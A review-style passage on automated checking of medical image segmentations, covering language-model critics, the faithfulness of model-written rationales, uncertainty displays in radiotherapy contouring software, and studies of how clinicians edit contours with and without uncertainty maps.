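Accepting every segmentation would have been right 60.4% of the time. Gemini did clearly better, but it accepted a third of the poor segmentations, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. Llama accepted only one poor segmentation, but it also rejected most of the good ones. With the same prompt, the choice of language model largely determined which kind of mistake was more common. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

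ResNet50, the best of the trained classifiers, reached 72.9%, five fewer correct answers than Gemini. Even this small gap is uncertain, because the classifiers' percentages imply 39 acceptable segmentations among the 96, while the language models' imply 58. Sheng's team may have tested the two groups on different images or labels.

The experiment measured only the verdicts, so the written findings could be wrong even when the verdict was right. In one published example, the model writes that a prostate contour "aligns well with prostate boundaries" and that "minor ambiguities may exist". It gives three component scores of 4 and an overall score of 4.2, without explaining the difference. A clinician could not check the remark about ambiguities, because it gives no location. Single slices also cannot show some typical faults of auto-contouring, such as a spinal cord contour that ends too early.

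### IR-SIS

Lou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a model's assessment to trigger a correction in *VLM-Guided Iterative Refinement for Surgical Image Segmentation with Foundation Models*. Their system, IR-SIS, segments instruments in images from keyhole surgery and endoscopy. A user describes an instrument in words, such as "bipolar forceps", and a version of the segmentation model SAM3 fine-tuned on surgical images produces a mask.

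A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, then draws a box around every instrument it detects. It doesn't write a critique. The software calculates two ratios from the boxes:

Coverage = |M ∩ B| / |B|

Overlap = |M ∩ b| / |b|

Here B is the area of all the boxes together and b is the box around the requested instrument. If both ratios exceed their thresholds, the software only removes specks and fills small holes. Otherwise it prompts SAM3 with the boxes that had poor results, segments those instruments again and repeats the check, up to a set number of rounds.

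These ratios are a crude measure of quality. Suppose a thin instrument lies diagonally across a box of 10,000 pixels and fills 2,500 of them. A perfect mask has an overlap of 0.25, while a mask that fills the whole box scores 1. Coverage also falls when the user has asked for only one of several instruments. Lou's team tuned the thresholds on a validation set, which helps with typical shapes, but neither ratio falls when a mask extends beyond the instrument.

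Refinement still improved the results. On endoscopy images unlike the training data, it raised the average IoU from 71.1% to 78.9%, or to 78.0% with an older version of the vision-language model. The study did not include a system that always segments again from the boxes, so the gain may come mostly from the boxes rather than the quality check. On a standard set of robotic surgery images, IR-SIS averaged 72.9% across instrument types, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. For the large needle driver, however, it reached only 49.7%, while an earlier method had reached 78.9%.

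A clinician can intervene at any round by drawing a box, adding a description or supplying a reference annotation, and this input overrides the automatic assessment. Lou and colleagues report that this improves accuracy further, but they give only example images and no measurements. The size of the improvement and the time it takes clinicians are therefore unknown.

### Models that write a rationale with the mask

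Some models produce a mask and a written rationale together. *Sim4Seg* (Song, Zhou and Shen, 2026) trained a model to outline a lesion and explain its diagnosis step by step, using X-rays, ultrasound, endoscopy, and photographs of skin and retinas. The training rationales came from another model, HuatuoGPT-Vision, which was given each image with the correct diagnosis and wrote reasoning that led to it. The rationales therefore show how someone could justify a known answer, which may differ from how a model reaches one.

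Training on these rationales raised diagnostic accuracy from 54.3% to 69.0%, compared with training on the diagnosis alone, but mask accuracy barely changed. One measure of overlap rose from 51.0 to 51.9, and another fell from 54.1 to 53.9.

Sim4Seg first produces a marker, which the segmentation part of the model converts into a mask, and then writes the rationale. Language models of this type generate text one piece at a time, and each piece depends only on what came before. The rationale therefore cannot have influenced the mask, although both come from the same image and network.

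In Jiang, Li and colleagues' *IBISAgent* (2026), the model writes a short piece of reasoning, then clicks on the image to add tissue to the mask or remove tissue from it. A separate tool, MedSAM2, updates the mask. The model sees the new mask laid over the image and either clicks again or stops.

Jiang's team again produced the training rationales from known answers. An algorithm compared each unfinished mask with the reference and placed the next click in the middle of an error. GPT-5, given this click and the location of the errors, then wrote a reason for it, and human annotators filtered the results. Later training rewarded the model for well-formed output, correct final answers, clicks that landed on errors, masks that improved at every step and short sequences. None of these rewards depended on whether the written reason explained the click.

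### Whether critic and segmenter make the same errors

A critic is most useful if it doesn't fail on the same scans as the segmenter. Suppose a segmenter fails on 10 scans and a critic misses 20% of failures. If the critic is equally likely to miss any of them, about 2 failures go undetected. But if 5 of the 10 have a cause that also makes the critic fail, such as a lesion too faint for either model to detect, the critic misses all 5 and 20% of the others, so about 6 go undetected. A test on artificially damaged masks could miss this problem, because the damage is unrelated to the causes of the segmenter's own failures.

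Shared errors are most likely when a model reviews its own work. In IBISAgent, the same model chooses the clicks and decides when the mask is good enough. If it mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule, it will probably accept a neat outline of the vessel. It is more likely to detect when MedSAM2 has extended the mask past the edge of a real nodule, because MedSAM2 is a separate model. Jiang's team added training examples in which the model reverses a wrong click, but they constructed those mistakes artificially. Song's team also had a "critical assistant" review their training rationales, but it was the same model, HuatuoGPT-Vision, with a different prompt, so they added a human check.

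A second model with different training should share fewer of the segmentation model's errors. SegAE, the Dice predictor, and the Hierarchical Clinical Reasoner are both reviewers of this kind. Sheng's study is a fair test of a second model because all 38 poor segmentations were real nnU-Net failures, and Gemini accepted 13 of them. Poor contrast or a motion artefact could mislead both models, since they work from the same image, but the study doesn't show how many of the 13 had a shared cause.

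A second model can also introduce errors. In *GenCellAgent* (2025), a system for microscope images of cells, an evaluation agent gives each mask a score and written feedback. The software uses the feedback to rewrite the segmentation prompt, tries again, and keeps the mask with the highest score. This procedure tends to favour masks that the agent overrates, so with enough attempts it could select a bad mask over a good one.

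Checks against anatomical rules differ most from the segmenter because a simple program can apply them without interpreting the image. It can check, for example, that the spinal cord contour has no gaps or that the bladder is in one piece. Such rules fail for different reasons than the segmenter does. They would flag a correct contour of a horseshoe kidney and pass a smooth, plausible bladder contour in slightly the wrong place. They are also less independent of the segmenter if they rely on its other contours. A rule that the target must not overlap the bladder gives the wrong result if the same tool drew the bladder incorrectly.

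Contouring guidelines are harder to turn into simple rules. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) describes a method for general images, not medical scans, in which a "supervisor" agent helps a "worker" agent refine its masks until they follow detailed written instructions. Such an agent must interpret both the text and the image, so it can misread either. Buchner and colleagues warn that software which looks up radiotherapy guidelines may retrieve a passage that is outdated or doesn't apply locally. They also note that nobody has yet shown a model that can outline a specific lymph node region from a guideline's description, so it is doubtful that a model could check such an outline.

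### Whether the words reflect what produced the mask

Unlike a critique, which only has to be right about the contour, a rationale also claims to explain how the model produced it, and a plausible rationale can be false. Buchner's team propose three ways to test the link between text and mask in models that take written instructions. Researchers can change a detail that should alter the contour, such as the side of the body, and check whether the mask changes as expected. They can also remove the text to measure how much it contributes, or rephrase it, which should leave the mask the same.

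The few results so far are mixed. According to Buchner and colleagues, a breast cancer model called LLMSeg added the regional lymph nodes to its target when researchers changed the patient's record to say that the cancer had reached them. VoxTell's outlines of lung tumours depended mainly on the location given in the prompt and hardly at all on the tumour's type or stage. That is reasonable for a visible tumour, but an accompanying rationale that cited the stage would be misleading.

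Eidex, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Refinement of Multi-sequence Glioma Subregion Segmentation with a Vision-Language Foundation Model*, ran a larger test of this kind. They adapted VoxTell to follow corrections such as an instruction to expand the tumour along its upper rim. They then compared correct instructions with blank ones and with contradictory ones, which said "shrink" where the correct version said "expand". The test used 250 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 100 patients from other brain tumour datasets:

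| Instruction | Dice, glioma | Dice, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (original VoxTell) | 0.774 | 0.527 |
| Correct | 0.796 | 0.550 |
| Blank | 0.762 | 0.520 |
| Contradictory | 0.770 | 0.504 |

The wording affected the masks, since correct instructions produced better masks than contradictory ones in both groups. But the effect was small, and on glioma a contradictory instruction gave a slightly better result than a blank one. A version given extra training without instructions reached 0.784 on glioma, so nearly half of the 0.022 improvement may have come from the training alone. The software wrote the correct instructions by comparing VoxTell's mask with the reference, which no clinician or critic could do for a new patient.

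Researchers could test a written critique by changing the mask and leaving the image alone. If they moved a prostate contour 1 cm towards the rectum, a model that examines the contour should report that it overlaps the rectum. If the model still wrote that the contour correctly excludes the rectum, its text would probably come from general knowledge of what prostate contours look like. Sheng and colleagues do not report such a test, but they acknowledge that language models sometimes produce unfaithful reasoning.

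### Fluent rationales and checkable critiques

Buchner and colleagues argue that a written rationale could make review less safe. A language model may justify a contour with reasons that the guidelines do not support, and fluent writing can make the contour seem more credible than it should. A reviewer would then have to resist a persuasive argument as well as a plausible-looking contour. In a system with several steps, the contour may also look sensible even though the software retrieved the wrong guideline, because a later error happened to cancel out the first. They want such systems to log every step and link each statement to its source, and they want a physician to verify the result. They concede that thorough verification could use up much of the time saved.

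This concern is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and only experiments with clinicians can show how large the effect is. There is also a good case for using words, because a heat map cannot express that a contour ends two slices too early or follows an old guideline. Words are especially useful for the clinical target volume, because its border doesn't depend on the image alone. Suppose the written rationale is that the target includes the lower neck because the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes there. A clinician who knows that the nodes are clear can see the mistake at once, whereas the contour alone might have looked like a cautious choice.

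Both arguments suggest that a critique should be quick to check. Consider this one, about a contour of the left parotid gland:

"The contour is generally accurate, but minor boundary errors may be present and review is advised."

The statement would fit almost any contour. To check it, the clinician has to review the whole gland, as she would have done anyway, and she may do so less carefully after reading "generally accurate". The instructions that Eidex's team used have a more helpful structure. They name the tumour region, the change, the place, the visible evidence and the approximate size, and they ask the model to leave everything else alone. A critique with the same structure might read:

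"On slices 42–45, the left parotid contour includes about 0.4 cm³ of the masseter muscle at its front edge. The muscle is brighter than the gland on this CT. Moving the edge back by up to 5 mm would correct this. This check covered only the border with the muscle."

She can now check each part against the scan:

| Part of the critique | How the clinician checks it |
|---|---|
| Left parotid, slices 42–45, front edge | Opens four slices and looks at one edge |
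| Includes the masseter muscle | Follows the muscle from a neighbouring slice to see whether it enters the contour |
| Brighter than the gland | Compares the CT values on either side of the suggested edge |
| About 0.4 cm³, up to 5 mm | Measures the strip and decides whether it could affect the treatment plan |
| Covered only the border with the muscle | Reviews the rest of the gland as usual |

Software could run some of these checks before she sees the critique. It could confirm that the contour appears on slices 42 to 45 and that the tissue in the disputed strip is brighter than the rest of the gland, and discard the critique if either claim is false. A false critique that passed these checks would still take some of her time, but she could reject it by looking at four slices.

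## Showing the model's self-assessment to clinicians

Software can show the same uncertainty values as colours, as a red or green flag, as extra outlines or as a list of slices to check first. With a colour scale, the clinician decides how much uncertainty is acceptable, whereas a flag applies a threshold that someone else chose. Much of the research on displays records which ones clinicians like, which may not be the ones that help them find errors.

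### Colour overlays

A colour overlay tints each voxel on the scan according to its uncertainty. The clinician has to compare the colours with a legend, decide which values need attention and still see the anatomy underneath. In a study of prostate radiotherapy, *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, oncologists could blend the uncertainty map and the contours in any ratio.

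Clinicians need to know whether the overlay shows probability or uncertainty. If the colour scale runs from blue for low to red for high, a voxel with a tumour probability of 0.99 is red on a probability map and blue on an uncertainty map. A voxel at the tumour's edge, with a probability of 0.5, is green on the probability map and red on the uncertainty map. A clinician who confuses the two maps could spend her time checking the middle of the tumour instead of the edge.

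The prostate study used the rainbow scale that its planning software offers for PET scans. Radiation oncologists in Groningen who tried a prototype for head and neck tumours also preferred a rainbow scale and found it intuitive, perhaps because they knew it from PET. However, a project outline from the University of Oldenburg notes that viewers see no natural order in rainbow colours and that equal steps in value do not look equal. A gradual change in probability can therefore look like a sharp edge where green turns to yellow.

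Some clinicians misread continuous uncertainty maps or find them hard to use. Ye, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Confidence Contours*, showed uncertainty maps of lung nodules to five people with medical imaging experience. An emergency doctor who had not worked with AI mistook the map for the brightness of the original scan. A radiation oncology resident expected such a map to slow their work because they would have to check the colour scale and the numbers. A radiology resident pointed out that the map doesn't show where to draw the line when reporting a nodule.

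### Adjustable probability thresholds

An adjustable threshold lets the clinician choose the cutoff herself. *Designing a User Interface for Semi-Automatic Tumor Segmentation* (Ziegfeld, 2022) describes an interface of this kind, developed with clinicians at the University Medical Center Groningen. It displays semi-transparent coloured contours at several probability thresholds, plus an overview of all of them on one slice. The oncologist picks the contour that best matches her view of the tumour and edits it. Ziegfeld hoped that seeing the model's certainty would make users less likely to trust it blindly or abandon it after a mistake.

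Nine experts in tumour delineation tried the Groningen prototype with the rainbow scale. They found the interface pleasant and easy to use, and said that the certainty maps generally helped them understand the predictions. The oncologists liked the slider, which turns the probability map into a single contour for editing. These tests assessed people's experience of the interface, so they don't show whether the contours improved.

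Similar sliders exist in research software. *Preoperative Brain Tumor Imaging* describes a plugin for the free image viewer 3D Slicer that lets users change the probability threshold of a tumour mask before editing it by hand.

Clinicians can mistake the number on the slider for a real probability. *Deep learning aided oropharyngeal cancer segmentation* (2023) tested a model's tumour probability maps on 25 patients, and the contours were closest to the reference at a threshold of 0.9. Lowering the threshold can only add voxels, so an oncologist who left the slider at 0.5 would probably have started with too large a contour.

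A slider also changes the whole contour at once, so a clinician who raises the threshold to remove muscle wrongly included on one side may cut off real tumour on the other. Because she picks the contour that looks right to her, its agreement with her judgement isn't independent evidence that either is correct.

### Binary flags

Clinicians often say they would rather have the software apply a fixed threshold. *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy* (Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with radiation oncologists and radiation therapists at three Dutch hospitals and one Belgian one. The paper gives the number of participants as 16, but its table lists 19. All four hospitals already used automatic contouring, but most participants had not come across uncertainty estimates. After an explanation, they all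 agreed that such estimates would help.

The researchers then showed them ten mock displays. Participants gave each one an overall score from 0 to 5 and a separate score for how easy it would be to learn, with 5 meaning that it was intuitive. The paper gives these averages for seven of the displays:

| Display | Overall | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Contour with confident parts in green and doubtful parts in red | 3.87 | 3.53 |
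| One red or green flag for the whole structure | 3.23 | 3.73 |
| Contour coloured on a continuous scale | 3.20 | 2.67 |
| Continuous uncertainty map in and around the contour | 3.11 | 2.50 |
| Red or green flag for each slice, with lines showing radiation dose | 1.79 | not given |
| Percentage for each slice | 1.77 | 2.23 |
| Percentage for the whole structure | 1.73 | 2.17 |

Binary displays were more popular than continuous ones that showed the same level of detail. The two-colour contour beat the continuously coloured one, and the flag for a whole structure easily beat the percentage. But the slice flag with dose lines, which was also binary, came close to last. Participants saw little point in slice flags because they would still have to go through every slice.

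Many of the clinicians said they had a "binary mind". They worried that colleagues would interpret a percentage differently, and wanted an agreed cut-off even if the software displayed a percentage. Several groups suggested showing a flag for each structure first, then a two-colour contour for any structure with a red flag. They thought the structure flags would be most useful in online adaptive radiotherapy, where staff update the contours and treatment plan for a session under time pressure.

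The participants gave their opinions from pictures and did not review a real case with the displays, so their scores for time saved were guesses. Some discussed the options with each other before scoring, and some gave only zeros and fives.

A binary flag can mislead by hiding how close a value is to the threshold. If software colours voxels red when their entropy is above 0.5 bits and green otherwise, a voxel with a probability of 0.88 (0.53 bits) is red and one with 0.90 (0.47 bits) is green. The red voxel also looks just as doubtful as one with a probability of 0.5.

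The bigger danger is that clinicians read green as "correct" when it only means the model is confident. They may skip checking a structure that is flagged green as a whole, and most of the expected time saving comes from skipping those checks. In Sahlsten's test on throat tumours, 8 of the 62 patients who would have had a green flag had poor segmentations.

Some participants suggested leaving the flag green when the model's uncertainty is high but a correction would not affect the dose. This would reduce unnecessary checks, but a clinician who later used the same contour for a different plan could not tell from the green flag that the model's uncertainty had been high.

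### Inner and outer contours

Two outlines can show a range of doubt without a colour scale. In Ye and colleagues' method, a person draws an inner outline around everything that definitely belongs to the structure, then extends a copy of it to include everything that possibly belongs. A network trained on these pairs predicts both outlines for a new image.

Thirty biology students tested the drawing method on the lung nodule images that radiologists had disagreed on most. They took an average of 44 seconds to draw a pair of contours, compared with 27 seconds for a single one, and found pairs more frustrating (4.2 versus 3.0 on a ten-point scale). The students agreed with each other more closely on the inner contour than on a single contour, but no more closely on the outer one, so people may differ less about what is certain than about what is possible.

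Across 144 configurations, the networks learned the pairs of contours about as well as single contours. The researchers then interviewed the five experts: an emergency doctor, a pathology researcher, a radiology resident, a radiation oncology resident, and a computer science PhD student working on pathology images. Each expert saw nodules with a single contour, a pair of contours, and a continuous map from a network with dropout.

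The experts generally preferred two contours when part of the nodule was in dispute, and were otherwise content with one. The radiology resident explained that some nodules have a solid core and a hazy rim, which radiologists may measure separately, so two contours match how they already report. The resident would rely on the inner contour and use the outer one if needed.

The pairs of outlines and the continuous maps came from networks trained on different annotations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the drawing style. A fairer test would turn one uncertainty map into two outlines and compare them with the original map. The study also didn't test whether the experts measured nodules more accurately with any of the displays.

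The outer contour can mislead clinicians into thinking that everything beyond it is safe. In the students' drawings, ordinary single contours often extended past it. An outer contour could also look identical on screen to a conformal margin with 90% coverage, although the contour is one annotator's judgement of what is possible and the margin is calculated from measured errors. Neither warns of a missed lesion, a problem Ye's team avoided by using only images cropped around a known nodule.

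### Several candidate contours

Some disagreements between models can't be shown with an inner and an outer contour. If one model places a tumour on the left side of the throat and another places it on the right, the display has to show two separate candidates. The clinician then compares the complete contours and chooses one, or uses parts of each.

Most of the clinicians Huet-Dastarac's team interviewed liked the idea of an alternative contour from another model, provided that it covered the whole structure and did not vary from slice to slice. Ideally, though, they wanted the software to choose the better contour, because choosing it themselves would waste their time. Clinicians would then no longer see that the models disagreed, which would remove much of the benefit for self-assessment.

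Showing candidate segmentations can also misrepresent how likely each one is. If nine of ten predicted masks include a nodule's hazy rim and one excludes it, a display with one contour of each kind suggests that the two are equally likely. Showing all ten would avoid this but clutter the image. Even then, a clinician could mistake the ten contours for the full range of possibilities, although all ten may share an error.

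### Guiding the user to the worst slices of a retinal scan

The displays described so far help users with the slice already on the screen. *Uncertainty-Guided Semi-Automated Editing of CNN-based Retinal Layer Segmentations in Optical Coherence Tomography* (Gorgi Zadeh, Wintergerst and Schultz, 2018) describes software meant to help them decide which slice to open. The software segments two layers of the retina. Deposits called drusen, an early sign of macular degeneration, appear where the layers move apart.

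A bar below the image has one cell per slice, coloured by uncertainty, and the user clicks a cell to open that slice. Each cell shows the highest uncertainty anywhere along the two layers, because even a short uncertain stretch may need correction. The software also colours the layers themselves. In six scans, the ranking of slices by uncertainty matched a person's quality ratings about as well as those ratings matched the measured errors.

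The software also has faster editing tools. If the automatic layer misses a deposit, the user clicks one correct point and the software recalculates the most plausible path through that point. Another tool smooths jagged stretches.

Two people corrected a scan of 145 slices that contained serious errors. One had helped to design the software and the other was new to it. Each corrected the same scan three times, first with a basic pen and line tool, then with all the editing tools, and finally with all the tools plus the uncertainty displays:

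| User | Basic tools | All editing tools | All tools and uncertainty displays | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 3,206 s | 1,860 s | 1,009 s | 3.2 times |
| Designer | 2,565 s | 1,227 s | 598 s | 4.3 times |

The last step cut the newcomer's time by 46% and the designer's by 51%, but the guidance to particular slices may not explain all of the reduction. At the same step, the software also began to colour the doubtful stretches within each slice, which would have helped even a user who opened the slices in order. Both users were by then correcting the scan for the third time and may have remembered where the errors were.

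To check the effect of memory, the designer repeated the last round two months later. It took 760 seconds, which is slower than 598 seconds but still 38% faster than the round with all the editing tools and no uncertainty displays. The designer did not repeat that unguided round, so there is no new time to compare with the 760 seconds.

The rule for ending each round also favoured guidance. The software compared the user's corrections with a hidden reference and stopped the round once the average error was below 5 pixels and no error exceeded 10. As Gorgi Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge, a user who corrected the worst slices first could finish without opening the rest. A clinician has no such reference, so she would have to check the remaining slices or risk missing errors there. For these reasons, the study can't show how much of the threefold saving came from directing users to the worst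 slices.

### Reordering slices in radiotherapy

In *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger form of guidance at a proton therapy centre in Delft. The participants were one radiation oncologist and one radiotherapy technologist, both head and neck specialists. Varian, which makes radiotherapy equipment and software, funded the research.

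The software listed the slices of each organ, sorted by a priority score that each clinician built from the model's uncertainty, the radiation dose and the "error". Uncertainty was the spread between ten predicted masks. The error was the true difference from the reference contour, but the researchers told the clinicians only that an automatic method had calculated it.

The clinicians first looked for errors in their usual way, without a ranking, and then used the ranked list. They had five minutes for each task and only marked the slices that needed editing; they did not edit them.

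The technologist and the oncologist both distrusted the uncertainty and error values and found dose easier to use. The technologist gave uncertainty and dose equal weight and ignored error, while the oncologist gave dose a weight of 65%, uncertainty 25% and error 10%. The error values therefore had the least influence on the ranking, although they were the only perfectly accurate guide to the mistakes. Neither clinician could have known that they were accurate, and a clinician seeing a good uncertainty map for the first time might be just as sceptical.

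Without the ranking, both clinicians scrolled through neighbouring slices from one end of the organ towards the other. With it, they had to jump around the scan, which they found cumbersome and tiring. The oncologist said that "jumping between slices is not logical" and disrupted the three-dimensional impression of the anatomy. The oncologist also struggled with the ordering and went through the right parotid gland from the lowest priority to the highest. The technologist followed some of the suggestions but repeatedly went back to reviewing the scan slice by slice.

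The researchers scored how soon each clinician reached the high-priority slices, with 0 for the ideal order and 1 for the worst. A random order would score about 0.4. The oncologist scored between 0.94 and 1.08 on the three organs analysed. After the researchers removed repeat visits, the technologist scored 0.92 on the brainstem but 0.39 and 0.34 on the parotid glands. Repeat visits worsen a clinician's score, although clinicians often go back to a neighbouring slice to check an error that spans several.

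With only two participants, the results mostly show what can go wrong. The technologist saw the same patient in both parts by mistake, and both clinicians had only one short session to get used to the software. Still, losing one's place in the anatomy is a plausible problem for anyone who reads scans in order. The retinal software avoided it by leaving the slices in their normal order and colouring the cells. Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues suggest presenting blocks of neighbouring slices together instead.

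### How much time could ranking save?

The Delft team then simulated the review of six organs in 42 patients with head and neck cancer. A simulated clinician took an average of 4.2 seconds to examine a slice, a figure from earlier research, and 1 second to correct every 10 wrong pixels. One version of the clinician examined every slice in order. Another examined only slices that contained errors, starting with the worst, and ignored deviations small enough for experts to disagree about. A third examined only slices where the highest dose exceeded a limit for the organ, starting with the highest dose.

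Because jumping between slices could slow people down, the researchers also ran both ranked versions with 4 extra seconds per slice. These are the averages per patient:

| Review | Slices examined | Share of errors on those slices | Total time | Total time with 4 extra seconds per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every slice in order | 140 | 100% | 1,036 s | not applicable |
| Ranked by error | 98 | 100% | 855 s | 1,233 s |
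| Ranked by dose | 96 | 68% | 659 s | 1,031 s |

Reviewing slices ranked by error took 17% less time than ordinary review if jumping between slices added no time, but 19% more if it added 4 seconds per slice. The saving would disappear at just under 2 extra seconds per slice, and a clinician who has to work out where she is in the scan could easily need that long.

Even this is a best case, because the simulation ranked slices by their true errors. A real uncertainty map would flag some correct slices and miss some wrong ones. The simulated clinician also corrected every error on the slices examined and never got tired.

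Ranking by dose saved more time, 36% if jumping between slices takes no time, but partly because it left about a third of the errors unexamined and therefore uncorrected. In the brainstem, the simulated clinician examined an average of 7 of 23 slices, which contained only 20% of the errors. In the submandibular glands, where most slices exceeded the dose limit, the examined slices contained over 90% of the errors, but the ranking saved little time.

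Skipping those errors could be reasonable if they don't affect treatment, and the two Delft clinicians preferred dose for this reason. High dose shows where a mistake would matter, but not whether the contour there is wrong, and the simulation didn't calculate whether the skipped errors would have changed the treatment. Dose is also unavailable when a clinician contours a new patient, because planners calculate it afterwards. In adaptive radiotherapy, the clinician can use the dose from the existing plan. Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues suggest using distance from the tumour target when no dose is available.

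Clinicians will probably be less willing to skip slices of the treatment target, where a missed error could directly affect whether the treatment works. Ranking slices for review may suit lymph node regions better, because they are large and tedious to check.

### Displays in commercial software

In 2024, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues suggested that the lack of uncertainty information in commercial contouring models may limit how much time they save. They also thought commercial planning systems were still a long way from using this information. Manufacturers may have added uncertainty displays since then.

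A planning system can show an uncertainty map without a dedicated feature. In the prostate study, the researchers imported their map into Eclipse, Varian's planning system, and displayed it with the colours meant for PET. A hospital could do the same only if its contouring software exports a map or staff can compute one from repeated runs of the software.

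## Correcting contours with and without uncertainty maps

Two experiments had clinicians correct the same contours with and without an uncertainty map to test whether it changed the contours they approved. Clinicians' opinions of a display don't show this. Oncologists in Sweden worked faster and edited less with the map, but it made no measurable difference in the Netherlands.

### Four oncologists and 35 prostate cancer patients

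The Swedish experiment is *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, which Viktor Rogowski and colleagues in Lund published in 2025. They used MRI scans of 434 patients to train nnU-Net to outline the prostate, which was the treatment target, and separately to outline the rectum. For each organ they divided the scans into ten parts and trained ten networks, leaving out a different part each time. The average of the ten outputs gave the draft contour, and their standard deviation gave the uncertainty map, coloured from blue at 0 to red at 0.5. Blue therefore means only that the networks agree, and some blue voxels may still have been ambiguous.

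Four radiation oncologists with 7 to 18 years of contouring experience took part. A fifth withdrew before the start for lack of time. The four met to agree on how to apply the contouring guidelines, then worked separately through 35 new patients in random order. In the first session, without the map, they rated the quality of each draft, edited it, and rated their confidence in the result. At least four weeks later, they repeated the task with the same patients and unedited drafts, this time with the map.

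Each oncologist noted the time needed to load a patient and edit both organs. The paper labels them B to E:

| Oncologist | Median time per patient without the map | Reduction with the map |
|---|---|---|
| B | 7 min (estimated) | none (same estimate) |
| C | 4.5 min | 0.7 min (15%) |
| D | 7.0 min | 1.0 min (14%) |
| E | 6.0 min | 2.0 min (33%) |

Oncologist B estimated the time instead of measuring it, so the evidence of faster work comes from three other oncologists. All three saved a statistically significant amount of time, but each test used one oncologist's times for 35 patients, so it can't show how much time another oncologist would save.

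All four oncologists changed fewer prostate voxels in the second session. The length of contour they redrew fell by a median of 34 to 171 mm, depending on the oncologist. Edits to the rectum showed no clear trend, although the same oncologists made them in the same sessions with the same kind of map.

Rogowski's team had expected the oncologists to concentrate on the most uncertain areas. To check, they looked up the uncertainty of every voxel an oncologist had changed, including those changed in the first session, when nobody could see the map. The largest difference between the sessions was in areas of low uncertainty. In the prostate, edits to voxels with an uncertainty between 0 and 0.1 fell by half. The researchers interpret this as greater trust in the model where the map showed low uncertainty.

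### Confidence, ratings and two unusual patients

The study summarises the change in ratings as the chance that a randomly chosen rating from the second session is higher than one from the first, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no change, and a lower value means lower ratings with the map.

| Oncologist | Quality of prostate draft | Quality of rectum draft | Confidence, prostate | Confidence, rectum |
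|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| E | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| All four | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

As a group, the oncologists became slightly less confident in their prostate contours and rated the rectum drafts slightly lower. Rogowski and colleagues don't expect changes this small to matter much clinically. But oncologist D became significantly less confident about both organs, while E became significantly more confident about both. The changes for B and C were not significant.

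D was the only one who did not find the map helpful, yet D's ratings changed the most. Asking clinicians whether a map influenced them may therefore be a poor way to find out. D's lower confidence did not lead to more editing or slower work. The map may have raised doubts about places D had considered settled, while making it easier to leave others alone.

The other three found the map useful, and one reported benefit was finding the regions of interest more quickly. A reported drawback was that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to make necessary edits outside the coloured region.

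The two sessions gave similar contours for most patients, but for six patients, one of the oncologists contoured an organ at markedly different volumes in the two sessions. Four of these cases came from oncologist E, who had also saved the most time. The researchers examined the largest disagreement for each organ.

In the prostate case, oncologist B edited the draft heavily in the first session (Dice of 0.91 between the draft and the edited contour) but left it almost unchanged in the second (Dice of 0.98). In the rectum case, the draft included part of a region with high uncertainty. E left that region out in the first session but included it in the second, after the map had highlighted it, and the contour was more than 25% larger. The map may have discouraged editing in one patient and encouraged it in the other, but the study doesn't show which contour was better in either case.

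### Six clinicians and ten rectal cancer patients

The prostate study always showed the map in the second session, so the map's effect can't be separated from the effect of repeating the task. *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem. Three of its researchers, including Maruccio, had also worked on the prostate study.

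The ten patients came from an earlier study in which five experts had each outlined the clinical target volume by hand. This target was the mesorectum, the fatty tissue around the rectum. For each patient, the researchers picked one of the five contours at random as the draft and used the variation between the experts to make an uncertainty map. They told the participants that a model had produced both.

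Six clinicians edited all ten drafts in each of two sessions, two months apart. In each session they had the map for five patients but not for the other five. In this counterbalanced design, half of the contours edited with a map came from each session, so practice should benefit both conditions equally. The researchers took the editing times from screen recordings and interviewed every clinician.

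These medians come from an abstract in the meeting book of the European radiotherapy society (ESTRO, 2026). The abstract reports the amount of editing as a volume, although it calls the measure added path length.

| Comparison | Editing time | Amount of editing |
|---|---|---|
| With the map | 4.2 min | about the same |
| Without the map | 4.1 min | about the same |
| First session | 6.2 min | 3.0 cm³ |
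| Second session | 3.4 min | 1.1 cm³ |

The map made almost no difference to editing time, while the second session was 45% faster than the first and involved 63% less editing.

In the interviews and questionnaires, clinicians said that workload, mood, memory and the first contour they saw influenced their decisions more than the map did. They had limited trust in the map and used it mainly to confirm decisions they had already made. This makes the map less likely to mislead them, but checking it after forming their own opinion gives them no reason to finish sooner. They thought maps might be more useful for poor contours, if clinicians trusted the maps.

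The result doesn't rule out a modest time saving. Editing times varied widely, with a spread of 3.3 minutes in both conditions. If the spread is a standard deviation, and the 60 contours edited with a map and the 60 edited without one were independent, the difference in average time would have a margin of error of about 1.2 minutes. Comparing each clinician's times with and without a map would reduce that margin, but the experiment could still have missed a 14% saving (0.6 minutes). A 33% saving (1.4 minutes), like oncologist E's, is harder to reconcile with the data.

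### How much could practice explain?

If Maruccio's team had always shown the map in the second session, they would have compared 6.2 minutes without it to 3.4 minutes with it. They could then have reported a 45% time saving from a map that had no measurable effect. Every time saving in the prostate study is smaller than 45%.

A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on practice. Suppose that repeating the task multiplies the editing time by r and the map multiplies it by m. In the prostate study, only the product can be measured:

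time in the second session / time in the first session = r × m

For oncologist D, the product is about 6.0 / 7.0 = 0.86. For oncologist E, it is about 4.0 / 6.0 = 0.67. The effect of the map then depends on what we assume about repetition:

| Time saved by repetition alone | Effect of the map on D | Effect of the map on E |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% faster | 33% faster |
| 10% | 5% faster | 26% faster |
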